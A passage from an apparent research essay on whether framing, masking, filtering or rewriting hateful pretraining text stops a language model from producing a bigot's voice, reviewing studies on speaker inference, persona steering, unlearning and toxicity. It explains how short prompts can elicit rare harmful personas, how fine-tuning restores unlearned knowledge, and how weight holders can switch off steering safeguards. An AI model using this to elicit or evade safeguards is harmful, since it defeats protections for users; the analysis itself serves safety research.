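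The difference between masking and removal appeared when the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the largest models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they used a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through RMU, a method for disrupting unwanted knowledge after training. Restoring the masked model took about three times as much text as restoring the RMU model, and restoring the model trained with the tokens removed took about thirteen times as much. The model that had read medical words without being trained to predict them therefore needed roughly a quarter as much text as the one that had never read them. Rathi and Radford had warned that visible tokens might let a model build useful internal representations of the subject. If the same is true of voices, a model that has only read Mr Hale's words would be easier to teach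 to speak like him than one that has never seen them.

It is uncertain whether this is true of voices. Medicine has its own vocabulary, and a model never trained to predict the word "catheter" will struggle to discuss one. But "Northtowners", "are" and "thieves" all occur in innocent sentences, where they would not be masked, so the model would still learn to predict them. Rathi and Radford found that models with medical tokens removed learned to decline medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, apparently because they could distinguish words they had been trained to predict from words they hadn't. They say that toxicity is harder to recognize, since a model will have seen the words of a toxic sentence in harmless ones too. They still expect their results to extend to filtering for character traits, and they may be right, but medicine seems a much easier case.

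All these methods also depend on finding the right tokens. If the classifier misses an insult, the model trains on it with the full ordinary loss. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added more errors, filtering quickly became less effective. Crude rules can also mask useful tokens. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives examples in which masking the first few tokens of every reply removes the words that contain the answer.

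Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, handle missed tokens by keeping the loss the same and controlling which parameters it updates. They set aside a small share of a model's parameters for an unwanted subject. Text labelled with that subject can change only those parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, trying to remove the Spanish while deliberately leaving some of it unlabelled. The unlabelled Spanish still mostly changed the parameters set aside for it, so deleting them removed more of the language than filtering did with the same labelling errors. Premise 1 is true throughout this training, since every Spanish word counts in the loss, but the finished model has lost much of its Spanish. However, the models were small, and Spanish is easier to tell from English than a bigot's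 own words are from a reporter's quotation of them.

Of the methods here, only the ordinary masking in chat training depends on who is speaking, which is possible because the chat format marks where the user stops and the assistant begins. SLUNG's treatment of a sentence depends on how toxic it looks. If Ms Ortiz wrote, "The claim that Northtowners are thieves is false," its classifier might well flag her sentence because it repeats the accusation, and the model would then not be trained to deny it. To mask only Mr Hale's words, a developer would first need software that could identify where they begin and end.

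## How a model works out who is speaking

In ordinary pretraining, nobody marks where Mr Hale's words begin and end. According to premises 2 and 3, a model still learns to distinguish them from the reporter's, using the surrounding text. A little probability theory makes both claims precise enough to test.

### A weighted sum of voices

Suppose that each word comes from one of several voices. The weight of voice $v$, written $w_v(x_{<i})$, is the probability, given the text so far, that $v$ produces the next word. Let $p_v(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ be the probability that this voice, if it is the one speaking, says $x_i$. The overall prediction is then a mixture:

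$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_v w_v(x_{<i})\, p_v(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses the same formula more generally, with a writer's style or a mathematical task in place of the speaker.

Each new word is evidence about who is talking. If the same voice keeps talking, the probability that $v$ is the speaker and also says $x_i$ is the product $w_v\,p_v$. Dividing by the total for all voices gives the new weight, which is Bayes' rule:

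$$w_v(x_{\le i}) = \frac{w_v(x_{<i})\, p_v(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_u w_u(x_{<i})\, p_u(x_i \mid x_{<i})}.$$

An unsigned forum post might begin "Northtowners are". Few posters talk like Mr Hale, so his voice starts with a weight of 0.01. His voice gives "thieves" a probability of 0.30 as the next word, and each of the other voices gives it 0.001. The mixture therefore gives it 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00399, or about one chance in 250. If the next word is "thieves", the weight on Mr Hale's voice rises to 0.003 / 0.00399, or about 0.75.

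The calculation is easier in odds. The odds on Mr Hale were 1 to 99, and his voice makes the word 300 times as likely as the others do, so multiplying the two gives new odds of about 3 to 1. A word that every voice uses equally often, such as "and", doesn't change the odds. Suppose the post continues "thieves and", and his voice gives "liars" a probability of 0.20 while the others give it 0.001. The mixture then gives "liars" about 0.15. If his weight were still 0.01, the mixture would give it about 0.003, so the first insult has made the second about fifty times as likely.

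How much a word reveals about who is speaking depends on the words before it. After "The claim that Northtowners are", a person about to deny the accusation is also quite likely to write "thieves". If the other voices give that word a probability of 0.15 there, Mr Hale's weight rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. A model that followed the rule would therefore not mistake Ms Ortiz's rebuttal for Mr Hale's speech, whereas GPT-4 sometimes mistook counterspeech for hate speech.

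### Changing speakers in the middle of a text

A forum post has one speaker, but a news report has several. The reporter writes "Mr Hale said", so those words are not evidence about Mr Hale in the way that an insult is. They matter because, in the training pages, the words after an attribution and an opening quotation mark nearly always belong to the person named. The formula needs an extra step for this, in which weight can pass from one voice to another before each word:

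$$w_v^{\text{next}} = \sum_u w_u^{\text{now}}\, T(v \mid u, x_{<i}),$$

where $T(v \mid u, x_{<i})$ is the probability that voice $u$ gives way to voice $v$ at this point in the text.

This is close to a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and produces the visible words. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used a mixture of such models to explain how language models pick up a task from examples in a prompt. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) points out that one large hidden Markov model can contain a finite number of smaller ones. If each smaller model is a speaker, a quotation is a move from one speaker's group of states to another's and back.

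Suppose that 'Mr Hale said, "' raises Mr Hale's weight to 0.95, and that "Northtowners are" leaves it there. The attribution alone has then raised the probability of "thieves" to about 0.285, roughly seventy times what it was in the unsigned post. Once "thieves" appears, his weight is almost exactly one, but it falls at the closing quotation mark. If the text returns to the reporter after that mark 99 times in 100, Mr Hale's weight is back at 0.01. If 'he added, "' came next, his weight would rise again, and his first remark would help to predict his second.

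Attributions have a large effect on real models too. Andreas discusses an experiment that used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A language model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed its sample answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained anything about the test questions. Premise 3 looks sound, although even with the Professor Smith prompt the model failed to answer 42% of the questions truthfully.

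Premise 3 has a frame affect only the weights, but the mixture formula also lets it affect $p_v$, which is conditioned on the earlier text. Mr Hale may speak more carefully in front of a judge than at a rally. Similarly, a model might learn that people say different things in articles that condemn them from the first line than in articles that merely report on them. An article's disapproval would then change the predictions for Hale's own words, as the stronger form of the rival expectation holds, and the formula would still be correct.

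### What training rewards

A model can predict quoted speech better if it tells the speakers apart. Suppose a set of pages quotes Mr Hale and Ms Ortiz equally often, always by name. Each has a favourite word that the other never uses, and chooses it 30% of the time at a certain point in the sentence. A model that follows the attributions can give the right favourite a probability of 0.30, for a loss of 1.20 nats when the word appears. A model that blends the two speakers can give it only 0.15, for a loss of 1.90. Tracking the speaker therefore lowers the loss by about 0.7 each time a favourite word appears, but doesn't help with the words they share.

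Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make this into a general account of base models. They treat the next turn in a conversation as a mixture over the speaker's hidden state (the emotions, beliefs and goals that the training data never records). Minimizing the next-token loss brings a model's predictions closer to the distribution of its training text, so with enough data and training, the model should approach the mixture of people who wrote that text. Kang and colleagues call such a model a persona mixture model.

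One study compared seven base models with chat-trained versions of the same models on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and travel bookings. People's actual replies were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own output. On three of the collections, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how much two sets of texts overlap, and the chat-trained models scored well below that.

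These results describe crowds, and a model could match the overall range of replies on Reddit without following any one person through a thread. Kang and colleagues say that base models may lose track of a speaker's state over a long context. To address this, they have a base model write several candidate replies and a chat-trained model choose among them.

They describe two other limits that matter for Mr Hale. Models find it hard to "unknow" things, so a simulated person tends to know more than the real one would. A model's Mr Hale might know crime statistics that a real Mr Hale would never have read. A short description also fits many people. If a prompt gives only his name and his opinion of Northtown, one run may make him a retired builder and another a schoolteacher. Neither is an error, because the model spreads probability over many possible Hales.

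### One author at a time

To see whether a network can learn to infer authors without labels, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who is equally likely to be any of the three types and writes down propositions that he believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network is an older kind of language model that reads one token at a time and updates an internal state.

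The trained network wrote articles as consistent as those it was trained on. Of the network's articles, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only type O. Andreas then trained a linear classifier to guess the author type of new articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token, and the classifier was right 98% of the time.

That figure is close to the best possible. If the two sets of propositions are the same size and don't overlap, a reader who sees five propositions and applies Bayes' rule goes wrong only when a type O author picks all five from one set. That happens in one type O article out of sixteen. Since type O authors write a third of the encyclopedia, the reader would be right about 98% of the time. This calculation isn't Andreas's, and he doesn't say that the sets had no overlap, but it suggests that the network's state contained nearly all the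 available information about the author.

He also tested whether this state affected what the network wrote. When he set the starting state to the average for type A articles, 89% of the samples were type A. The rest were type O, which means that the network had mixed the two sets of beliefs.

Researchers had found something similar by accident some years earlier. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (usually one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training text did not include star ratings, but one unit came to track whether a review was favourable. On film reviews from another website, a cut-off on that unit separated positive from negative ones with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%.

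The network wrote favourable reviews when Radford and colleagues held the unit at a high value, and unfavourable ones when they held it at a low value. The control was imperfect, since one of the unfavourable samples begins "Great little item" before a complaint about how hard it is to fix to a crib. The network also did less well on whole documents than on sentences, which Radford and colleagues attributed to its focus on the last few sentences.

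The unit tracks an attitude, which is only part of a voice. But it is an example, from real text, of a network learning something about writers because that helped it predict their next letters.

### Several speakers in one text

In both experiments, each document has one author, so evidence about that author accumulates from the first word to the last, and the network never has to switch to another speaker and back. The argument about Mr Hale depends on the network being able to do this, because his sentence appears in somebody else's article.

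Andreas gives an example from a version of GPT-3 in which Pat watches somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt describes Pat as somebody who has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat predicts the ball will land first. The text then explains that this prediction is wrong, so it contains both a character's mistake and a narrator's correction. This is a single chosen example, though, and Andreas also shows the same model contradicting itself within a few sentences.

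Dialogue is a more systematic test. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) had people chat with a 2.7-billion-parameter model in a fantasy game where each side plays a character. The model took on its partner's identity in about 6.5% of its utterances, compared with 1.3% for human players, and did so at least once in 35% of conversations. In one, while playing a guest who meets a thief, it said, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!" When the researchers lengthened the model's memory to cover the whole conversation, the rate rose to 7.4%.

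A separate model that they trained only to identify speakers did much better, choosing correctly between the two characters about 90% of the time. It could also update its guess after each word. In a scene between a sea witch and a mermaid, one line was "Hey there Mermaid!" After the first two words, the model had 55% confidence that the sea witch was speaking. After "Mermaid!" its confidence rose to 99.8%. The name multiplied the odds by about 375, a slightly larger factor than for "thieves" in the forum post. When "Sea Witch" replaced "Mermaid" in the greeting, the model switched to the mermaid.

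More recent models have a similar problem. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. Depending on the model and the setting, an agent took on its partner's role in between 5% and 70% of the conversations, as when a customer began to talk like the hotel. Models that reason at length before answering did so in 32.8% of conversations, and other models in 37.7%. This usually happened after seven or more turns. Instructions to stay in role made it less common but did not eliminate it, and a fixed format for replies reduced the rate to 9%.

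In the formula's terms, weight seems to shift towards the partner as the partner's words fill the context. But these were chat-trained models, and those playing customers slid into the seller's role more often than the reverse. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may favour the business side of a conversation. If so, some of the failures happen because the models fall back on a familiar role, and a base model reading a newspaper would not necessarily share them. GPT-5 had the lowest average failure rate of the companies' models, and several generations of models have come out since.

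Other tests reach different results because they measure different abilities. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) found that language models working from the text of recorded meetings predicted who would speak next better than people or models trained specially for the task. The earlier conversation was critical to these predictions, and both people and models did badly where speakers changed often. This is evidence about $T$, the rule for passing from one speaker to another. Working out who said something seems to be harder. *M3-SLU* (2025), a test of how well models understand conversations with several speakers, reports that models failed to distinguish the speakers accurately even with correct transcripts, and that they were better at understanding what people had said than at identifying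 who had said it. *Can MLLMs Generalize to Multi-Party dialog?* (2025) gives a few examples of replies that ignore the roles of particular participants.

*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) provides the best evidence that a network has internal parts for separating speakers. Das gave three audio language models recordings of six people reading aloud in turn, and asked what one of the speakers was talking about. Without modification, the models described the right speaker in only 6% to 16% of trials, worse than guessing. Das then examined attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens feed into the current prediction. He took the text-only language model that each audio model was built on, or in one case a close relative, and gave it six written passages with a question about one of them. He identified the hundred heads whose attention moved most consistently to whichever passage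 he asked about.

Forcing the same hundred heads in the audio models to attend to one speaker led the models to describe that speaker in 81% to 95% of trials. Forcing a random hundred heads from the same range of layers did so in 12.5% and 15% of trials in two of the models, but 45% in the third. So language models seem to learn, from text alone, some way to keep one stretch of words separate from another. However, the written passages were labelled "Segment 1" to "Segment 6", which is much more help than a newspaper gives. Describing a passage is also a different task from continuing it in its author's voice.

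Premise 2 therefore holds in part for models. They pick up a good deal about who is speaking but lose some of it as conversations grow longer. A model that loses track of a speaker after a few turns may also lose track of a warning several paragraphs back, so this matters for disapproving frames as well as for hateful voices.

### Whether the weights behave as Bayes' rule says

A model could track speakers by a rough method that has little to do with the formula. Two recent studies tested this more directly, both using chat-trained versions of Meta's Llama models.

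Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, wrote Bayes' rule for one persona $c$ against everything else, $c'$. In logarithms, the odds become a sum:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

For Mr Hale in the forum post, the equation gives −4.60 + 5.70 ≈ 1.11, which corresponds to the earlier odds of 3 to 1. In one experiment, researchers showed a model up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered questions about itself as, for example, a psychopath would, and then measured its answer to a new question. They also steered the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. If examples supply evidence and steering changes the starting odds, the two effects should add in the equation, and they did. The probability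 of answering in character rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, and steering shifted the whole curve left or right. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

Bigelow and colleagues had to give each further example less weight than the one before. The simplest version of the rule would weight independent pieces of evidence equally, but statements from one persona overlap a good deal, so some discounting is reasonable. The answers in these tests were also only "Yes" or "No", which is very different from a speech in Mr Hale's own words.

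In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested whole passages by having a 70-billion-parameter model answer a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. He measured how surprising each answer was to the model under its original prompt and under a helpful-assistant prompt. Over the first twenty tokens, average surprise was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt. By the eightieth token much of the gap had closed, as expected if the model gives more weight to a character after processing more of that character's speech.

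G.'s main experiment fits the mixture account less well. He gave the model one of 22 personas, showed it short summaries written under the others, and asked whether it had written them. If the model were weighing up all the voices, its answer should depend on how well its own persona predicts the text compared with the persona that wrote it. For distinctive personas such as the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare, that comparison explained almost none of the model's answers. Comparing the persona with the default assistant explained them much better. The model also claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries when it was the pirate, but only 30% of the pirate's when it was the dragon. G. speculates that a chat-trained model can compare the voice in its prompt only with the assistant, because it has no ready access to the other voices. This doesn't refute the mixture account, since judging authorship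 is a different task from predicting the next word, but it makes it unwise to assume that a model compares every voice it has learned at every word.

### Whether the network contains the voices at all

A more basic objection to talk of weights is that the formula can be true of a model that has nothing like a voice inside it, because one can split any probability distribution into a mixture in many ways.

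If a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and somebody draws one and tosses it ten times, the result is always ten heads or ten tails. A machine with no coins in it can print the same results with the same probabilities by choosing the first letter at random and then repeating it. Similarly, a network might continue in Mr Hale's manner only because it has learned that insults follow insults. The mathematics also doesn't favour splitting text by speaker over splitting it by topic or website, or giving every document its own voice. The same objection applies to the split into well-behaved and ill-behaved sources that Wolf and colleagues use in their proof. Andreas raises the related difficulty that training often settles on the wrong hidden variables when several would fit the data.

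The usual reply is to look inside the model. Even the coinless machine has to store its first letter, and anyone who found where it was stored could read which kind of coin the machine was imitating and switch the output by changing the letter. The classifier that read author types from Andreas's network is a probe of this sort, and resetting the network's state is the corresponding change. If a single change of state alters everything that follows in the way a change of speaker would, the network has something that functions as a voice, which is enough for the argument about Mr Hale.

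Probes alone are weaker evidence, because a network may hold information without using it. Shuster and colleagues added layers to their dialogue model to identify which character was speaking. When they trained only these layers, and let them read only the part of the model that writes replies, the layers picked the right character out of 427 in 39% of cases. Training the rest of the model on the task as well raised accuracy to 87%. But the model's replies stayed in character no more often than before, and human judges found it taking its partner's identity in 10% of its utterances, compared with 7.4% for the original model.

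It is also easy to choose the wrong heads. Das chose one set by whether their attention shifted with the question, and a second by how much they attended to the relevant speaker. In one of his three audio models, the two methods agreed on only 4% of heads. The first set steered that model to the chosen speaker in 99% of trials and the second in 1.7%, although in the other two models the second set did considerably better than random heads.

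Steering also doesn't show that a model stores each speaker separately. The unit that Radford and colleagues found was used for every reviewer in the collection, and the network represented an angry customer as one setting of that unit combined with whatever else it had inferred about him. Mr Hale may be a similar combination of hostility, plain speech and the subject of Northtown, each of which the model has also learned from other people's writing. The model could then produce something very like him from abuse of other towns, even if every page that quoted him had carried a warning or been missing from the training data.

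## What it means to say that a model can produce a voice

If a model can piece together a passable Mr Hale from other people's abuse, it can clearly speak like him in some sense. Premise 4 is that a learned voice remains available to any prompt that makes it likely, and whether this is interesting depends on what "can" means. It might mean that the voice has a nonzero probability, that it appears at a useful rate under some ordinary prompt, or that it appears after a little further training.

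### Three senses of "can"

A language model gives almost any string a probability above zero, because the softmax function gives every token some probability. Even an untrained model that picks uniformly at random from 50,000 tokens would write "Northtowners are thieves" about once in 125 trillion attempts, if each word is one token. If a model can produce a voice whenever that voice has a probability above zero, then framing never removes a voice, but neither does deleting every page about Northtown or not training the model at all. The argument's conclusion is then true, but not because of anything specific to framing.

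A claim that a voice appears at a useful rate has to specify the rate and the kind of prompt. If a model continues a certain opening with abuse 2.6% of the time, someone who tries once will probably see nothing wrong, but someone who tries 25 times has a 48% chance of seeing abuse at least once, and someone who tries 100 times has a 93% chance. The prompt matters just as much, since it could contain only Mr Hale's name or three paragraphs of his speeches.

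For one kind of prompt, we can tell from a model's training whether it can produce a voice. Suppose a base model has learned to predict pages that quote Mr Hale's accusation beneath a printed warning. A user who copies the top of such a page, including the warning, will get the accusation about as often as the pages contain it. So a frame, such as this warning, can't make a base model unable to produce the words it leaves in place. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model will also produce them without the warning, or go on to accuse some other town. If a developer has rewritten the pages to remove Mr Hale's words, training no longer guarantees that the model can produce them even when the prompt includes the warning.

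"After a little further training" needs a stated amount, because enough examples could teach Mr Hale's manner to a model that had never read an insult. It also helps to know whether the extra training taught the model something or uncovered something it already had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how to tell. The researchers filtered a sensitive area of biology out of some models' training data. They let other models learn the subject normally, then applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. When they fine-tuned both kinds of model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models knew no more of the subject than before. Since the articles could hardly have taught the subject, the circuit-broken models must still have had the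 knowledge. By the same reasoning, a model that began accusing Northtowners after being fine-tuned on cookery books would already have had the voice.

### What it costs to make a rare voice likely

A developer might try to make Mr Hale rarer by deleting most of the posts that sound like him. Suppose this cuts his starting weight in an unsigned forum post from 1% to 0.01%. A telling phrase is still 300 times as likely from him as from anybody else. The odds on him start at 1 to 9,999, and one such phrase raises them to 300 to 9,999, a weight of about 3%. A second phrase, if independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 300 again and brings his weight to about 90%.

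| Starting weight | After one telling phrase | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 90% | 99.96% |
| 0.0001% | 0.03% | 8% | 96% |

The evidence a prompt needs grows in proportion to the logarithm of his rarity. If the developer removes 99 of every hundred of his posts, he becomes a hundred times rarer, but the user has to add only a few more words. The addition is about four fifths of a telling phrase, because the logarithm of 100 is about 0.81 times the logarithm of 300.

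In practice, supplying the extra evidence probably takes more phrases than this, because phrases from one person overlap and each adds less evidence than the one before. In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, the evidence from $N$ examples grew roughly as $N^{1-d}$, where $d$ is a discount between zero and one. Cutting Mr Hale's weight from 1% to 0.01% doubles the logarithm of the odds against him. Bringing him back to even odds then takes twice as many phrases as it did at 1% if there is no discount, and four times as many if the discount is one half, an illustrative value.

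This formula predicted well how many examples would make a persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and actual numbers. But Bigelow and colleagues had picked personas that they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. Their results therefore show how quickly a model adopts a voice it can produce, but not which voices it can produce.

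Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this arithmetic: if a model's distribution is a weighted sum of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, and the ill-behaved part has a weight $w$ above zero, differs from the other by at least $\beta$ per sentence and behaves badly after every possible prompt, then some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

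sentences brings the whole model's average behaviour to within $\epsilon$ of the level assumed for the ill-behaved part.

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly a sentence indicates that it came from the ill-behaved part. For sentences that part produces, $\beta$ is a lower limit on the average logarithm of the ratio between their probability under that part and their probability under the other. For a phrase 300 times more likely to come from Mr Hale, the logarithm is 5.7. The term $\log(1/w)$ again accounts for the rarity of the ill-behaved part.

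Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for chat-trained Llama 2 models. Their estimates of $\log(1/w)$ ranged from 18 to 30, which corresponds to a weight on the bad behaviour of between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Their estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 5 to 20. For one behaviour, disagreeableness, the ratio of the two was about three sentences, close to the number actually needed. These numbers are rough because nobody can extract the "ill-behaved part" of a real model, so the researchers substituted a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly.

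The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part behaves badly after every possible prompt, and this assumption matters most for framing. Suppose a model has learned that Mr Hale makes accusations beneath a warning and talks about farming everywhere else. The theorem doesn't cover this Mr Hale, because he isn't ill-behaved after every prompt. A user could still bring out the accusations by supplying the warning, but that would depend on how well the model had learned its training pages, and no amount of Hale-like text without the warning would be guaranteed to work.

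Under further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues also consider placing a well-behaved text before the user's prompt. The prompt length guaranteed to overcome this text grows in proportion to the text's length, but only logarithmically with the voice's rarity in the training data. If real models behave at all like this, a disapproving passage in the context may be a greater obstacle to producing a voice than the voice's rarity in training.

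### Whether the training text decides which voices exist

The table and the theorem both start from a set of voices that already have weights. If the training text determined which voices were in the set, a developer could delete every hateful page, and no prompt could then make the model produce Mr Hale's voice.

In an early comparison, the language model that wrote the least toxic text without a prompt lost most of that advantage when it continued other people's sentences. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-1, trained on books; GPT-2 and GPT-3, trained largely on web pages; and two versions of a model called CTRL, one of them meant to write like Wikipedia. Each model first wrote 10,000 short passages without a prompt, and an automatic detector scored their toxicity. The Wikipedia version of CTRL was clearly the least toxic. Each model was then given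 the first halves of about 100,000 sentences from the web and wrote 25 continuations of each. The Wikipedia version produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the harmless openings, compared with 48% to 60% for the other models. For toxic openings, the figures were 82% for the Wikipedia version and 85% to 90% for the others.

Gehman and colleagues explain that both versions are the same model, which takes a token at the start of its prompt naming the kind of source to imitate, although at one point they describe the Wikipedia version as trained only on Wikipedia. Because the model is the same, the comparison shows more about the effect of framing the prompt than about the effect of the training collection. All the models had also learned from text containing some abuse, so none of them could show what a model trained without abusive text would do.

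More than 1,200 openings drew at least one highly toxic continuation from each of the five models, and these are more relevant to Mr Hale. Many were toxic themselves, but the harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase. We would expect to find quotation marks there if they signal a change of speaker, but Gehman and colleagues noticed the pattern by reading examples and didn't test it separately.

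They also trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents. The share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%, and the share of toxic openings with one fell from 88% to 59%. Further training on toxic documents instead raised the shares to 77% and 96%. Adding clean text late in training made abuse much less frequent, but an ordinary prompt could still produce it.

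Deleting toxic text before training is a better test of whether the corpus matters. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes such a test on small models, using a training collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them all significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences had contributed to the bias. When a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences and kept their meaning, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the larger model introduced its own biases. But bias scores are indirect evidence about voices, because a model might show little bias on a standard test and still continue a rant when a prompt begins one.

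### When toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues ran the opposite experiment by adding 4chan posts to about 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They trained two models for each proportion of 4chan posts.

The researchers gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about various groups, and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They also steered the models by adjusting the 30 attention heads whose activity differed most between toxic and harmless text, shifting that activity away from toxicity. Because steering can damage a model in other ways, they also measured the loss on general web text. Lower is better for both numbers in the table.

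| Steering | Clean text only: toxicity (loss) | With 10% 4chan: toxicity (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Comparing the two models under strong steering favors the one trained on 4chan, because its loss rose much more. It is fairer to compare that model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. The 4chan model is still less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and much less damaged (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88). The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up around 10% of the training text. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean one.

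Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks represent rare features. A network has to represent more features of text than it has dimensions, so some features overlap. In a toy network, they found that a rare feature overlapped heavily with others and that the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. Similarly, a model trained on little abusive text may represent abuse along a direction it also uses for unrelated features, so steering along that direction would disturb those features too. Results from the larger models fit this explanation, since a simple classifier detected toxicity from a model's attention heads more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan.

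The advantage depends on somebody applying the steering. The researchers ran an automated search for prompts that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded 82% of the time against the model trained with 10% 4chan text and 80% against the clean one. With strong steering, it succeeded 38.5% and 46% of the time, but on 200 requests the difference between the two models could easily be chance. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can leave the steering off, and would then have a model that writes more abuse than the clean one.

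The clean model's score without steering is the most informative number in the table about which voices exist. The model had read almost no toxic text, yet it scored 41.4, and training on 4chan posts raised this by only about eight points. C4 is not perfectly clean, and an automatic tool may give a high score to a continuation that only repeats words from a hateful prompt. Even so, leaving abuse out of the training text seems to have prevented less abusive output than one might expect.

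### Voices that a model never read

The clean model's score suggests an objection to any list of voices compiled from the training data. A model may also assemble a voice from parts of other people's, or copy one from the prompt. If a user supplies three of Mr Hale's sentences, a model that is good at continuing text can probably write a fourth even if its training data included nothing by him. The conclusion about framing would then be true, but mostly because no treatment of the training data, including deletion, would remove the model's ability to write in his voice.

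Filtering has worked much better on detailed knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents on biology that could have harmful uses. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. They scored no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Apparently they couldn't work out the missing facts from what else they had learned.

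The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps had been enough for researchers to undo safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still copy, and they answered well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer.

Rathi and Radford found something similar with medicine, where filtering set larger models back further relative to unfiltered ones. So greater general ability did not help the models reconstruct the subject, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The larger filtered models could still recognize medical words, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

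O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. They point to the models from *Safety Pretraining*, in which filtering out harmful text gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning. They call this speculation, and the two sets of models differed in much besides what the filters removed. But it fits the results on toxic text and the difference in how hard it is to get data for each kind of retraining. Hateful posts are free, while O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the collections and tests that included theirs. They think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power.

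A model's ability to copy from its prompt also matters more for tone than for knowledge. Someone who can find a dangerous fact and put it in a prompt could have just read it, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so the model may add little. But a person can use a model to turn three of Mr Hale's sentences into ten thousand more, and a large part of the harm of abuse comes from its quantity.

Most real voices combine tone with knowledge. Suppose Mr Hale's favourite story is that Northtown's council stole the flood relief money in 1987. A model that had never read the story could still write a bigot who accuses Northtowners of something, but it would mention the flood money only by luck. A model can learn those details even from a newspaper article that repeats the story to refute it. Deleting the article, or rewriting it without the story, would keep the details from the model, but adding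 a warning at the top would not.

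## Rewriting harmful text in another speaker's words

Rewriting a harmful page is meant to keep details like the flood money while replacing the voice that tells them. Maini and colleagues rewrote enough web pages this way to produce about 100 billion tokens of new text. Their instructions to the rewriter left very little harmful speech to frame, although they describe the method as putting harmful material in context, which sounds like the disapproving frame in the argument.

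### Scoring the pages and rewriting the milder ones

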